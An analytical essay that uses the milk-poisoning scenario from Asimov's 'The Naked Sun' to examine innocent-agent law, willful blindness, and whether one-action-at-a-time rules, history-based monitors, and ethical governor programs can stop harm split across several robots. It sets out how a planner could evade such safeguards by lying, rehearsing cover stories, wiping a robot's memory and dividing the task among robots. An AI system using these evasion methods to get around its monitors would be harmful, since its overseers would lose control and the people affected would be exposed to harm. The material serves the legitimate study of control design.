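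The serving robot has a good excuse, because it poured the milk itself and the glass looks no different. The mixing robot's excuse is weaker. The man's story about an experiment fits the unidentified liquid and the glass of drinkable milk, but not the order to forget. Someone who only wanted to see what a liquid does to milk would gain nothing by wiping a robot's memory. The order therefore gives the mixing robot a reason to be suspicious while it can still ask questions.

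How much a robot should ask depends on what asking costs. Let *p* be the chance that a task is part of some harm, *q* the chance that a question would reveal and prevent the harm, *L* the size of the harm and *c* the cost of asking, with *L* and *c* on the same scale. Asking is worthwhile when

$$p \, q \, L > c$$

A very small *p* can be enough. Parfit argues that nuclear engineers can't ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail catastrophically on a given day, because many reactors with many components will soon run that risk a million times. Suppose that robots serve each of Solaria's twenty thousand people ten drinks a day. If one drink in a million were poisoned, someone would die about every five days. Solaria also has ten thousand robots for each person, so a robot could easily spare a few seconds to ask about a dinner before serving it, which would be far less disruptive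 than refusing to serve it.

The planner's best defense is to keep *q* low. Asking more questions doesn't make a robot safer if only the planner knows the answer. Asking him what the liquid is achieves little, because he will lie. The serving robot could ask every other robot in the house by radio whether anyone had touched the glass, but the mixing robot would honestly answer no, because it has forgotten.

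The mixing robot is therefore in the best position to prevent the death, provided it acts before it forgets. It would have to ask what the liquid is and how it could check, who will empty the glass and when, whether anyone else might pick it up first, and why it must forget. It could also tell the household's other robots that nobody should drink from that glass, a precaution that doesn't depend on the man's honesty. An honest experimenter would lose nothing by this, since he has already said that the mixture will be thrown away. A murderer would have to forbid the warning, which would give the robot a much better reason to refuse.

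## Accomplices, innocent agents and divided knowledge in law

In the milk case, Leebig called the man who gave the order the murderer, and Baley called the robots that man's instruments. A criminal court would agree with both. An accomplice knowingly helps someone else commit a crime, and courts punish him for his own part in it. An innocent agent has no guilty knowledge, and courts attribute his act to the person who used him to commit the crime. Neither robot knows that it is helping to poison anyone, so both are innocent agents, and the planner is as guilty of murder as if he had mixed the drink and carried the glass himself.

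Robots are not legal persons, and a prosecutor might not need this doctrine to convict the planner. A court could treat a robot as an elaborate trap, and someone who kills with a trap commits murder by his own act. The planner is guilty either way, but cases about people who unknowingly help with crimes are a better guide to what Solarians could expect of their robots, because such people, unlike traps, sometimes become suspicious.

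### The laudanum on the mantelpiece

In 1840, English judges decided a case much like Baley's. Catherine Michael worked as a wet nurse in a lady's house, while another nurse, Sarah Stephens, looked after Michael's nine-month-old baby, George. According to the report of *R v Michael* reprinted in Chaplin's *Cases on Criminal Law*, Michael gave Stephens about an ounce of laudanum, a solution of opium, on March 27. She said it was proper medicine for the baby and told Stephens to give him a teaspoonful every night. A teaspoonful was enough to kill a child, and the jury later found that Michael intended it to kill George.

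Stephens took the laudanum home and left it on her mantelpiece. She thought the baby didn't need medicine and never meant to use it. On March 31, while she was out for some hours, her five-year-old son took the laudanum down and gave the baby much more than a teaspoonful, and the baby died.

Michael stood trial for murder at the Central Criminal Court that April. The court told the jury that it was murder if she had handed over the laudanum intending Stephens to kill the baby with it, and an "unconscious agent" had given it to him while she still had that intention. The larger dose made no difference. The jury found her guilty, but the court postponed judgment so that the country's senior judges could decide whether she had "administered" poison to the child when she was not there. All but two considered the case, and they unanimously agreed that the conviction was right.

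Michael's plan had failed by the time the baby died. The helper she chose had ignored her instructions, though not out of suspicion, and the boy gave the laudanum without instructions from anyone. In Baley's example, the planner similarly never speaks to the robot that serves the milk. In both cases the planner puts a poison into a household under a false description, and somebody there gives it to the victim without being asked. Michael killed her baby through a clumsy plan and chance, although Leebig said that a robot murder would take very clever orders.

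### The rule in the Model Penal Code

Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's model for state criminal laws, a person is accountable for someone else's conduct if he has the state of mind the offense requires and "causes an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in that conduct. Legislators elsewhere have adopted nearly the same words, as in the Marshall Islands provision in UNODC's *§2.06. Liability for Conduct of Another; Complicity*.

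The word "causes" limits the rule. A treatise passage headed *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code* explains that the defendant must have manipulated or otherwise used the person who acted, and that the person's innocence alone isn't enough. Baley's planner clearly manipulates the mixing robot by lying to it. It is less clear whether he uses the serving robot, which would have served a glass of milk that evening anyway. He caused it to serve poison but not to serve a drink, so the answer depends on how the court describes the conduct. The same difficulty arises with Stephens's son. A prosecutor could avoid it by treating the poisoning of the milk as the planner's own act, carried out through the mixing robot, and the serving as a consequence he was counting on.

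Under Kentucky's version of the Model Penal Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *Liability for conduct of innocent or irresponsible person*, "innocent" people include those who lack legal capacity, those unaware of the criminal nature of the conduct or of the defendant's purpose, and anyone else who lacks the state of mind required for the offense. Either robot would qualify as unaware if robots counted as people.

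Some crimes can be committed only by certain people, so an outsider can't commit them through an innocent agent. *11.3 Innocent agency*, from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, gives the example of an outsider who threatens a federal official into abusing his office. The official may have the defense of duress, but attributing his conduct to the outsider doesn't make the outsider an official. This gap could help someone who used a robot to do what only a doctor or a security chief can be punished for doing, but it wouldn't help Baley's planner, because anyone can commit murder.

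### The boy with the arrow and Gladia

In chapter 12 a boy at the nursery shoots an arrow at Baley, not knowing it is poisoned, and misses. He resembles Stephens's son, whom English law in 1840 considered too young to commit a felony. If the boy on Solaria is also too young to be responsible, he is an innocent agent whatever he intended, and whoever supplied the poison is guilty of attempted murder.

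Suppose the boy is old enough to be criminally responsible. If he thought he was shooting harmlessly past a visitor, he is still innocent. If he meant to hit Baley but didn't know the arrow was poisoned, he is guilty of assault. Lawyers sometimes call such a person a semi-innocent agent, because he is guilty of something less than the planner intends. The person who poisoned the arrow used the boy's ignorance to turn an assault into a murder, and a court would have little reason to treat the poisoner as less guilty because the boy was partly to blame.

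Gladia is a harder case than the mixing robot, which would have refused if it had known what it was doing. The novel's solution is that she killed her husband after all. The ruined robot in the laboratory had detachable arms, and in a rage she struck him with one that it had handed her. She knew she was hitting a man with something heavy, though not that Leebig had arranged for the arm to be there and wanted her to use it. She might have a partial defense based on her state of mind, but ignorance of Leebig's plan isn't much of an excuse for the blow.

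Courts are reluctant to attribute one adult's free choice to another. In 2007 the House of Lords held that a man who supplies heroin is not guilty of manslaughter if a fully informed adult freely injects it and dies. Gladia was not fully informed, and her rage makes it doubtful how freely she chose. Still, she was much less of an instrument than the robot was. A prosecutor might do better to charge Leebig as an accomplice, since he deliberately helped with a killing that she carried out. Oddly, the planner would then be the accomplice, and the person he exploited would be the principal offender, who doesn't know she has an accomplice. The robot that gave her its arm remains an innocent agent, assuming it didn't understand what she would do with it.

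### How much a helper may know

An innocent agent doesn't have to be completely ignorant. In *R v Bannen*, another case in Chaplin's collection, a man asked Charles Carter, a die-sinker in Birmingham, to make dies for two sets of whist counters. One counter was to have the queen's head from a shilling on one side and the name of a club in Blandford on the other. The second was to have the words "one shilling" and a wreath, as on the coin, on one side and the name of a club in Exeter on the other. All the dies had to be the same size. The customer later asked Carter to finish the two coin faces first. Those two faces together made a die for striking shillings.

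This is divided harm, and the customer used a false story about card players much as Baley's planner uses one about milk. The plan failed because Carter noticed something odd in the directions and told the Mint's agent. The Mint instructed him to fill the order. At trial the defense objected that the customer had made nothing himself, and that Carter had committed no felony because he was following the Mint's instructions. The trial judge referred the point to the country's senior judges, who heard it in 1844. There the defense also argued that Carter couldn't be an innocent agent because he knew what the dies were for. All but one of the judges present rejected this. They distinguished innocent knowledge from guilty knowledge, and found Carter's innocent because he had no intention of helping a forger. The customer was therefore guilty as though he had made the dies himself.

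The planner made the mistake of letting Carter see all the directions. If the planner had ordered the queen's head from one workshop and the wreath from another, each would have had only one odd counter to make. Either die-sinker might still have been suspicious, but neither could have matched the two faces.

Ignorance of the other participants does not excuse someone who knows he is taking part in a crime. In *R v Kirkwood* (1831), also in Chaplin, an engraver agreed for £20 to copy a bill from Heywood's bank in Manchester. He cut the plate, found suitable paper and handed over twenty-seven printed bills for somebody else to fill in. There was no evidence that he knew who would fill them in or what the others had arranged. The judges upheld his conviction because he knew that someone would complete the forgery. A planner's helpers are still guilty if he hides only names and timetables from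 them, and they become innocent agents only if he hides the crime itself.

A helper can also suspect a crime and choose not to find out. Courts call this willful blindness and generally treat it as equivalent to knowledge. *Willful Blindness and Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (Blackman, 2011) quotes the Supreme Court's account of the doctrine, under which defendants can't escape liability by deliberately shielding themselves from clear evidence of critical facts. The usual justification is that such people are as much to blame as those who know.

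*Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (Alito, 2011) was a civil dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by its competitor SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment* recounts that Pentalpha then asked an American patent attorney whether it had the right to sell its fryer, without mentioning that it had copied SEB's. The Supreme Court held that someone who induces others to infringe a patent is liable only if he knows that their acts infringe it, but that willful blindness is enough to meet this requirement. Justice Kennedy dissented because he did not think willful blindness could substitute for knowledge.

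According to FindLaw's summary of the decision, the Court's test requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. Pentalpha kept its attorney ignorant and then relied on the attorney's opinion, so in a sense the company was both the planner and the one who preferred not to know.

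A robot on Solaria could hardly be willfully blind about poison, because the First Law would stop it from pouring a liquid it thought was probably deadly. A human servant might be, if he guessed what was in the bottle and told his employer not to explain. But most helpers never become that suspicious. A servant who thinks there is a one in fifty chance that the liquid is poison is not willfully blind if he pours it, because he does not believe that poison is highly probable. He may be guilty of a lesser offense, such as manslaughter, depending on how careless he was. Still, a one in fifty chance of killing someone is far more than enough reason to ask what the liquid is. Courts set the threshold high because they are deciding whether to punish someone as if he had known. A rule meant to prevent deaths would have to require helpers to ask at a much lower level of suspicion.

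### What a bank knew

In Baley's milk case, the two robots together have all the information needed to prevent the death. If they were employees of one company, an American court might say that the company knew all of it. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, an appeal decided by Bownes (1987).

Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On thirty-one occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough visited the same branch of the Bank of New England and handed one teller two to four checks at once. Each check was for less than $10,000, but the teller gave him all the money together, and it always came to more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. (The law has separate rules about splitting up cash transactions, but the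 court treated each visit as a single withdrawal.)

The bank had committed a crime only if it willfully failed to report, which required knowing that it was supposed to report. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew in the course of their work, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on thirty-one counts but acquitted McDonough. It also acquitted two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, of helping the bank break the law.

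On appeal, the bank argued that this instruction let the jury convict it for negligently maintaining a poor communications network. A deeper objection is that knowing something requires a mind to put the relevant facts together, so adding up what several people know can attribute to the bank knowledge that nobody had. If one clerk knows that a customer withdraws cash with several checks, and another knows that several checks count as one withdrawal, neither knows that a report is due. The objection is even more serious for intention, because one clerk can supply a fact that the other lacks, but the intentions of two people who each mean no harm cannot add up to a wish to break the law.

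Bownes replied that corporations divide up knowledge by dividing up work. He called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a bank with the structure common to large corporations, and quoted an earlier court that would not let a corporation plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had grasped the full import of the information. Otherwise a company could protect itself by making sure each employee saw only a small part of what it was doing. This is a good reason for the rule, but it justifies holding companies responsible for failing to combine what their employees know, which isn't quite the same as saying that the companies know it.

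The trial judge also gave the jury less freedom to combine employees' intentions than to combine their knowledge. Jurors had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank as an institution had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. The second finding depends on what the organization did to inform its staff and check on them, and doesn't require the jury to combine several innocent intentions into a guilty one.

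The case is also a weaker test of collective knowledge than its reputation suggests, because there was strong evidence that individual employees knew enough on their own. Murphy and Orlandella knew about McDonough's withdrawals and about the reporting duty. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". A May 1983 memo to all branch managers and head tellers explained that several transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day had to be reported. Employees thought McDonough might be a bookie. The jury convicted the bank and none of the people in it, which looks strange, but the head tellers' acquittals don't show that they were ignorant. The jury may have thought that they hadn't intentionally helped.

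The bank's rule fits a Solarian household awkwardly. Gruer owned the robots on his estate, so if a court added together what they knew and attributed it to the establishment, the victim would count as knowing about the poison in his own glass. The reasoning works for the bank because the bank chose how to divide its work and could have combined what its staff knew. In the milk case, an outsider divides the work and orders the mixing robot to forget, so by the time someone drinks, the robots' combined knowledge is no longer enough for a warning. A court could still ask why the manufacturers built robots that will forget such things when told to, which seems a more promising way to assign responsibility.

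### Intending to take part

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz explains shared wrongdoing without assuming that groups have minds of their own. He holds that a person is accountable for what a group does if he intentionally participates in it, whether or not his own contribution made any difference. One of his main examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and hardly any could have changed the outcome by staying home, but each intended to do his part in destroying the city.

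Kutz bases accountability on participatory intention, the intention to do one's own part in something that people are doing together. Individuals hold this intention, so he doesn't need to posit a group mind. A person need not want the result or know everyone else involved, as long as he sees his act as a contribution to the shared project. Kirkwood the engraver had such an intention. Parfit's harmless torturers have one too, so Kutz can hold them fully accountable without settling Parfit's dispute with Kagan about unnoticed pain.

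The murderer's robots are innocent on this account. The serving robot doesn't know it is taking part in anything beyond dinner. The mixing robot does have a participatory intention, but the project it means to join is an experiment on milk that the planner made up, so that intention can't make it accountable for the killing. The same is true of the nurse's little boy. Carter, by contrast, knew he was making a forger's dies, but he was taking part in the Mint's plan to catch the forger.

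Kutz's account has difficulty with people who take part in harm without sharing a project. Drivers who pollute a city's air are each making their own trip, and a shopkeeper who sells a tool he suspects will be used in a burglary may care only about the sale. Kutz recognizes this difficulty and looks for weaker forms of participation in such cases. The theory also seems incomplete for careless helpers. A servant who should have asked about the bottle did wrong by not asking, even though he never meant to join a murder. A court can treat that failure as negligence, but an account of complicity based on intention will mostly miss it.

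### After the verdict

The doctrines of innocent agency therefore deal well with the murderer Baley describes, if someone catches him. Catching him would be much harder on Solaria than it was to catch Michael in London. Stephens could tell a court who had given her the laudanum and what Michael had said about it. The mixing robot would remember nothing, and Solaria has no police to question it. Punishment can also deter other planners, but only if they expect to be caught.

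Even a certain conviction would come too late to save the person who drank the milk. Michael went on trial in April for a death in March, which happened because a five-year-old could reach the laudanum on the mantelpiece. The verdict changed nothing in other households that kept laudanum. Similarly, a robot that a court has found blameless will serve the next glass in the same way, because nobody has given it a reason to act differently.

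## Rules that judge one action at a time

To save the drinker, the robots need a rule they can apply before anyone drinks the milk. The Solarians think the First Law is such a rule, but each robot applies it only to its own next action, so both go ahead. Any rule applied this way has the same limit, however well it is worded.

### The proof

A single-action rule permits or forbids each action based on that action alone, so it amounts to a set *P* of permitted actions. Because earlier actions don't affect what is permitted, robots may perform the actions in *P* in any order and any number of times.

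In the milk case, let *a* be adding the liquid, *s* serving the glass and *d* pouring the milk away. The Solarians want robots that will help with a harmless experiment (*a*, then *d*) and will serve an ordinary glass of milk (*s*). They don't want robots to add the liquid and then serve the glass (*a*, then *s*).

1. The rule permits the experiment, so *a* is in *P*.
2. The rule permits ordinary serving, so *s* is in *P*.
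3. Since *a* and *s* are both in *P*, the rule permits *a* followed by *s*, and the drinker dies.

A rule that judges one action at a time must either allow the murder or forbid something harmless. In the milk case, the drinker dies only if the milk is both poisoned and served, so a ban on either step also forbids that step when it would do no harm.

The same proof works for a harmful sequence of any length, provided each of its steps also occurs in some harmless sequence that the rule has to permit. Every step is then in *P*, so the rule permits the harmful sequence too. If a step has no harmless use, the condition fails, and the rule can ban that step without blocking any harmless sequence. For instance, nobody needs a household robot to fire a blaster at a person. A planner therefore has to build his murder out of steps that people want robots to perform anyway, and the proof doesn't show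 how hard that is.

The proof also holds regardless of how intelligent the robots are or how wisely somebody chose the list. Giving each robot its own list doesn't help either, since the mixing robot needs *a* on its list and the serving robot needs *s*. Solarian households already work much like this, because their robots are specialists.

A harmful sequence can even consist of one action repeated. If one spoonful of a medicine cures a patient and twenty kill him, a single-action rule that permits the first spoonful also permits each of the other nineteen.

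### What it costs to ban a step

The Solarians could still prevent the murder by banning one of the two steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people give robots 100,000 orders to add something to food or drink, and that one of those orders is part of a poisoning. A ban on adding things would stop the poisoning, but it would also block 99,999 harmless orders to add things like salt, sugar or sauce. Each refusal of a harmless order is called a false block.

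The ban protects a Solarian from only one method of harm, though he might think that protection worth having to salt his own soup. A planner could still have a robot rinse the glass in poison before anyone pours the milk, or hand a heavy object to somebody in a rage. Each method needs its own ban, and each ban would also block harmless actions, so a household with enough bans to be safe would have very little left for its robots to do.

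A narrower ban works better. Suppose that the robot can't identify the substance in 1,000 of the 100,000 orders, and that the poisoning is one of them. Refusing only those orders stops the poisoning and wrongly blocks 999 harmless orders, about a hundredth as many as the broader ban. This rule would be sensible in a real kitchen, because few people need a robot to add liquids it can't identify to their food. It fails if the planner learns of the ban and puts the poison in a vanilla bottle.

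Programmers can cause a false block without noticing. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, describe a smart-home program that could turn on the lights and start an evacuation. In their test case, the house is on fire in the dark. They scored people's safety at +10 and the lights at −1 for using electricity, and expected the program to turn on the lights and get everyone out. But it followed a version of the principle of double effect, a Catholic theological principle that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The lights counted as slightly bad and people needed them to escape, so the program rejected the plan. Although it evaluated the lights and the evacuation together, unlike a single-action rule, it made the same mistake as a ban by rejecting a good sequence because of one step.

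### Describing the act more fully

One objection to the proof is that it treats serving pure milk and serving poisoned milk as the same action. A better list would permit "serving untampered milk" and leave out "serving tampered milk". The robots could then help with the experiment and serve ordinary drinks, but not commit the murder.

This is logically sound, since any rule about the past can be turned into a list of permitted actions by writing the past into the name of each action. But the robot then has to tell which action it is about to perform, and the two glasses look the same on the tray. They differ only in whether someone tampered with the milk an hour ago. If the robot has a record of that hour, it is following a history-based rule, under which whether an action is permitted depends on what was done before it. If it has no record, it will mistake the poisoned glass for an untampered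 one and serve it.

A robot can sometimes detect the effects of earlier actions. If the serving robot could test milk for poison, it could refuse to serve a poisoned glass without knowing anything about the mixing robot. It seems fair to treat whatever a robot can observe at the time of an action as part of that action, and to let a single-action rule use it. The proof then applies to the differences that the robot can't observe, and the planner has to find a poison that the test misses.

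### Judging each act by its risk

Another objection is that a robot needn't sort actions into permitted and forbidden ones at all. It could estimate the risk *r*(*x*) of each action *x* and refuse when the risk exceeds some limit *t*. If the estimate depends only on the kind of action, however, this is just another way of drawing up the list:

$$P = \{x : r(x) \le t\}$$

In the invented example, any order to add something to food gets an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000, whether the order is to add salt or poison. If the robot's limit for acceptable risk is higher than that, it carries out all 100,000 orders, including the poisoning, and if the limit is lower, it refuses them all.

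The First Law sets no acceptable level of risk, so a robot that took it literally would use a limit of zero. It would then refuse even a risk of 1 in 100,000, and with it nearly all its work. Nor can it round such a risk down to zero, for the same reason that Parfit's nuclear engineers can't. If each of *n* actions has an independent risk *r*, the chance that at least one of them does harm is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

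A robot that carries out 100 such orders a day carries out 36,500 a year. If each order has a 1 in 100,000 chance of harming someone, the robot has about a 31% chance of harming someone within a year and a 97% chance within ten years. To keep the total risk below 1%, it would have to stop working permanently after 1,005 orders, or about ten days. It would also have to count its orders, which a rule that judges one action at a time does not allow for.

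Estimates of harm would be better if they were based on more than the kind of action. The order to forget should raise the mixing robot's estimate, but nothing would raise the serving robot's.

### Monitors with a memory

Computer security has a well-developed theory of history-based rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors, which are programs that watch another program run and halt it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way.

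One of Schneider's examples is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, which keeps it from leaking what it read. A rule that judges one action at a time could prevent this only by banning all reading or all sending, and both are useful. Schneider's monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where the program may read or send. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read", and if the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it.

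A monitor for the glass of milk could work the same way:

| State of the glass | Robot adds an unidentified liquid | Robot serves the glass | Robot empties and washes the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Glass becomes suspect | Allowed | Glass stays clean |
| Suspect | Glass stays suspect | Monitor halts the robot | Glass becomes clean |

This monitor permits the experiment and the ordinary drink but prevents the murder. A single-action rule is equivalent to a monitor with one state, so the milk case requires only one more. The monitor needs to react only to unidentified additions. People eat or drink almost everything they have a robot season or sweeten, so reacting to every addition would cause nearly as many false blocks as an outright ban.

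Schneider also proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. A run that breaks such a property does so after a finite number of steps, and no later step can repair it. Monitors are limited in this way because they can base decisions only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do next or might have done in a different run.

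The man's promise that somebody will throw the mixture away is not a safety property, because the monitor can never detect that it has been broken. Somebody may still empty the glass, however long it has been standing there. But the monitor doesn't have to rely on the promise if it stops robots from serving the glass until one of them has emptied it.

The second half of the First Law, which forbids harm through inaction, is a problem for any monitor that can only halt things, because halting a robot doesn't save a drowning person. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. A deadline in seconds doesn't help, because time keeps passing after the program is halted.

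Even a safety property is enforceable only if the monitor detects every relevant step. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the policy's definition of sending must include them all. A Solarian monitor would likewise have to cover every way of getting a liquid into a drink, including through the pitcher or the ice. The system being monitored must also be unable to change the monitor's record. If the mixing robot keeps the record in its own memory, the order to forget erases it, and the monitor goes back to treating the poisoned glass as clean.

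### The Chinese Wall

Basin et al. (2012) point out that Schneider's monitors can enforce history-based access control, in which the files people may open depend on the files they have already opened. A well-known example is the Chinese Wall, a policy that keeps financial analysts from advising a company when they have inside knowledge of a competitor. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash (1989) turned it into a mathematical model that groups competing companies into classes and lets each analyst see the files of at most one company per class. The computer keeps a table of who has opened what.

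Suppose a firm has files on one bank and two oil companies, and a new analyst makes three requests:

| Request | Files already opened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | None | Allowed |
| Bank A | Oil Company A | Allowed |
| Oil Company B | Oil Company A and Bank A | Refused |

If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the computer would have refused access to Oil Company A instead. A new analyst may open either one, so a rule that judges one action at a time would have to permit both actions, and one person could then open both.

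The firm could avoid this by deciding in advance which companies each analyst may see. Brewer and Nash tried to do that with the Bell–LaPadula model, a military scheme that gives every person and file fixed labels. Fixing access in advance takes away the analysts' freedom to choose, and it fails when a manager asks one analyst to cover for a sick colleague. The labels show which files the analyst was allowed to open, but not which ones were actually opened, so the manager can't tell whether the new assignment creates a conflict.

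The computer has to keep one record for each human user, covering every program that person uses. Brewer and Nash warn that if it kept a separate record for each program, someone could open one oil company's files with one program and its competitor's with another. Baley's planner uses two robots in much the same way. If each robot has its own record, neither record shows both the mixing of the strange liquid and the serving of it. The household would do better to keep a record for each glass or, if it can tell who gave each order, for each person who gives orders.

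Two analysts can also break the policy between them even if neither has opened the files of two competing companies. Analyst A may be allowed to see the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, while analyst B is allowed to see those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If analyst A copies information from Oil Company A's files into the bank's, analyst B can read it there, despite working on the competing oil company. The bank's file is like the glass of milk, because one person puts something in and another takes it out.

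Brewer and Nash prevent this with a second rule, which forbids an analyst to write in one company's files while able to read another company's confidential information. The rule works, but it also stops an analyst who can read two companies' files from writing in either. (It makes an exception for information disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from.) An equivalent rule on Solaria would keep any robot with access to strange liquids away from food and drink. That would stop Baley's mixing robot, but it would also stop the genuine experiment with milk.

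### Weld and Etzioni's First Law for software

Computer scientists have tried to program versions of the First Law itself. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, wanted to make software agents safe enough to release. They gave the example of an agent that receives an order to free up disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. Their agents work out a whole plan before acting, and a constraint called *dont-disturb* applies to every step of it. If *C* is a condition to protect, *W*₀ is the state of the world at the start and *W*ⱼ is its state after step *j*, a plan of *n* steps satisfies the constraint when

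$$\text{if } C \text{ holds in } W_0, \text{ then } C \text{ holds in } W_j \text{ for every } j = 1, \dots, n$$

For the deleted files, *C* could be the condition that every document is still on the disk or has a copy on tape. Before adding a deletion to its plan, the agent checks whether the deletion would make *C* false. If so, it looks for a way to keep *C* true, such as copying the file to tape first, and leaves the deletion out if it finds none.

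This rule is history-based, because whether it allows a deletion depends on whether an earlier step made a copy. It is stronger than Schneider's monitors in one respect, since the agent can examine the steps it intends to take later. Schneider left such analysis outside his class and said that how much it adds was an open question.

A single robot that planned to add poison and then serve the milk would fail the check if it knew what the liquid was. It would have to fetch a fresh glass or refuse. With two robots, both plans pass. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly and that nothing else changes the world. Dividing the task breaks both assumptions. The mixing robot's plan ends with a spoiled glass that nobody drinks, because it leaves out the other robot. The serving robot starts from a false *W*₀, in which the milk is pure. Weld and Etzioni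 ended their article by asking how to weaken these assumptions.

They also defined a milder constraint, *restore*, which requires an agent to clean up after itself. A mixing robot with this constraint might empty the glass once the experiment was over, which would save the drinker. But the user's goal overrides *restore*, so the planner only has to order the robot to leave the mixture where it is.

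They also had no good way to program the half of the law about inaction. They considered making an agent guard against harm caused by anyone, but worried that it might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for danger.

### Governor programs

Roboticists at Bristol and Liverpool took a different approach. They added a separate program, a governor, which checks a robot's options by simulating the outcome of each. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes one that Alan Winfield and others built for small wheeled robots, with other robots playing the humans. When a human heads for a hole, the governor scores each outcome at 0 if the human is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. The robot gets in the way because a collision is better than a fall. When one human was in danger, the robot saved it every time. With two in danger, it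 saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

A governor is close to a single-action rule. It predicts the outcome of each option from the robot's present picture of the world, but keeps no record of how the world got that way. In effect it draws up a new list *P* at every moment. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the wheeled robots evaluated every possible action, while a later version on humanoid robots evaluated a sample. Simulating more actions wouldn't help in the milk case, because every simulation would start with the same mistake about the glass.

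The mixing robot would simulate adding the liquid, predict that the man will throw the mixture away, and find no harm. The serving robot would simulate carrying a glass of milk to someone who wants one, and also find no harm. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, tested a governor that ranked tasks by Asimov's laws. They told it in advance which objects were dangerous, and it assumed that the human did not know. The robot could protect the human because it was better informed, whereas in Baley's scenario the planner knows more than the robots.

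Proving that the software is correct doesn't solve this. Dennis and Fisher recall that they checked the same governor's choices for every possible ranking of two or three tasks. Whenever it chose a task that broke the Third Law, all the alternatives broke the First or Second. This guarantees that the program ranks tasks correctly given its beliefs, but not that its beliefs are true. Bremner and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing of such programs that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". The serving robot also acts for the right reasons, because it doesn't know the drink is poisoned.

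*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) proposed a governor that could simulate not only single movements but also whole tasks and goals, such as delivering a package to a certain room. It could detect the harm if one robot's errand included both adding the liquid and serving the milk. Vanderelst and Winfield also wanted the robot to infer what the people around it were trying to do, so it could warn someone carrying a package towards a dangerous room. A robot that could infer the planner's goal would refuse to touch the milk. They called a general and reliable model of human behavior "a daunting challenge", and hoped that models of particular situations would be enough. Their examples were factory workers and road users, who have no reason to hide where they are going.

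## Rules that judge actions together

When Leebig promises in chapter 14 to make robots more foolproof, he has in mind something close to a robot that could infer what people are trying to do. The Solarians also have simpler options, some of which need little more than the radios their robots already carry.

### Asking why, and remembering the answer

A robot that understood people well would ask the man in the milk case why it had to forget. That would stop a planner with a careless cover story, but everyone else would have to justify their orders to their kitchen robots, which Solarians would find tiresome.

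A planner can get past such a robot by convincing a neighbor that the experiment is real and asking the neighbor to give the order. Even a robot that is excellent at detecting lies would find none, because the neighbor believes what they are saying.

He could also rehearse at home, trying one story after another on his own robots with plain water and ordering them to forget each attempt. If each story has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* stories works is

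$$1 - 0.95^n$$

A robot that refuses nineteen times in twenty has a more than 90% chance of accepting at least one story by the forty-fifth, so it gives little protection against someone who can keep trying without leaving a trace.

A robot that refused all orders to forget would remember the first forty-four stories and find the next one very suspicious. It could still save the drinker if it saw someone pick up the glass. But people have decent reasons to want a robot to forget some things, such as a private quarrel. The robot could satisfy most of them by keeping the memory but mentioning it only if someone was in danger.

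The planner would then have to get rid of the robot instead of its memory. Before dinner, he could send it to the far end of the estate, where it would still believe that someone had emptied the glass. He could even order it to destroy itself, and it would comply if it saw no danger to a human, because self-preservation ranks below obedience. A ban on forgetting would therefore have to cover every order that puts a robot's memory out of reach, including orders to go somewhere else, which household robots receive all day.

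### Sharing what the robots know

The murder Baley describes would fail if the mixing robot had to warn the other robots about the glass by radio, even if it forgot about the liquid a minute later.

The more the robots share, the more messages they have to send and check. If 10,000 robots on an estate each performed 100 actions a day and announced them all, they would send a million messages a day, or about twelve a second. The radios could perhaps handle that, but the robots would also have to look for dangerous combinations, and a million actions form about 500 billion pairs. If one harmless pair in a billion looked dangerous, the household would have 500 false alarms a day. The robots would do better to announce only a few kinds of action, such as adding something unidentified to food or drink, but a planner who knew which kinds they announced could choose a different one.

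Sharing also spreads lies. If the planner tells the mixing robot that the liquid is vanilla, it will tell the other robots the same, and every robot in the house will believe it. The robots also can't share what none of them saw, so the planner could poison a bottle himself on his own estate and send it as a gift.

### Sealed packages

After the attack on Gruer, Baley eats only from sealed packages. He doesn't need to know which robots handled his food or what orders they had, as long as the food was safe when it was sealed and the seal is intact. A check at the last step works however many robots the planner used. For Baley, the drawback is little more than some dull meals. A household that wanted fresh food would have to test every dish instead, and throw away good food whenever a test wrongly flagged it.

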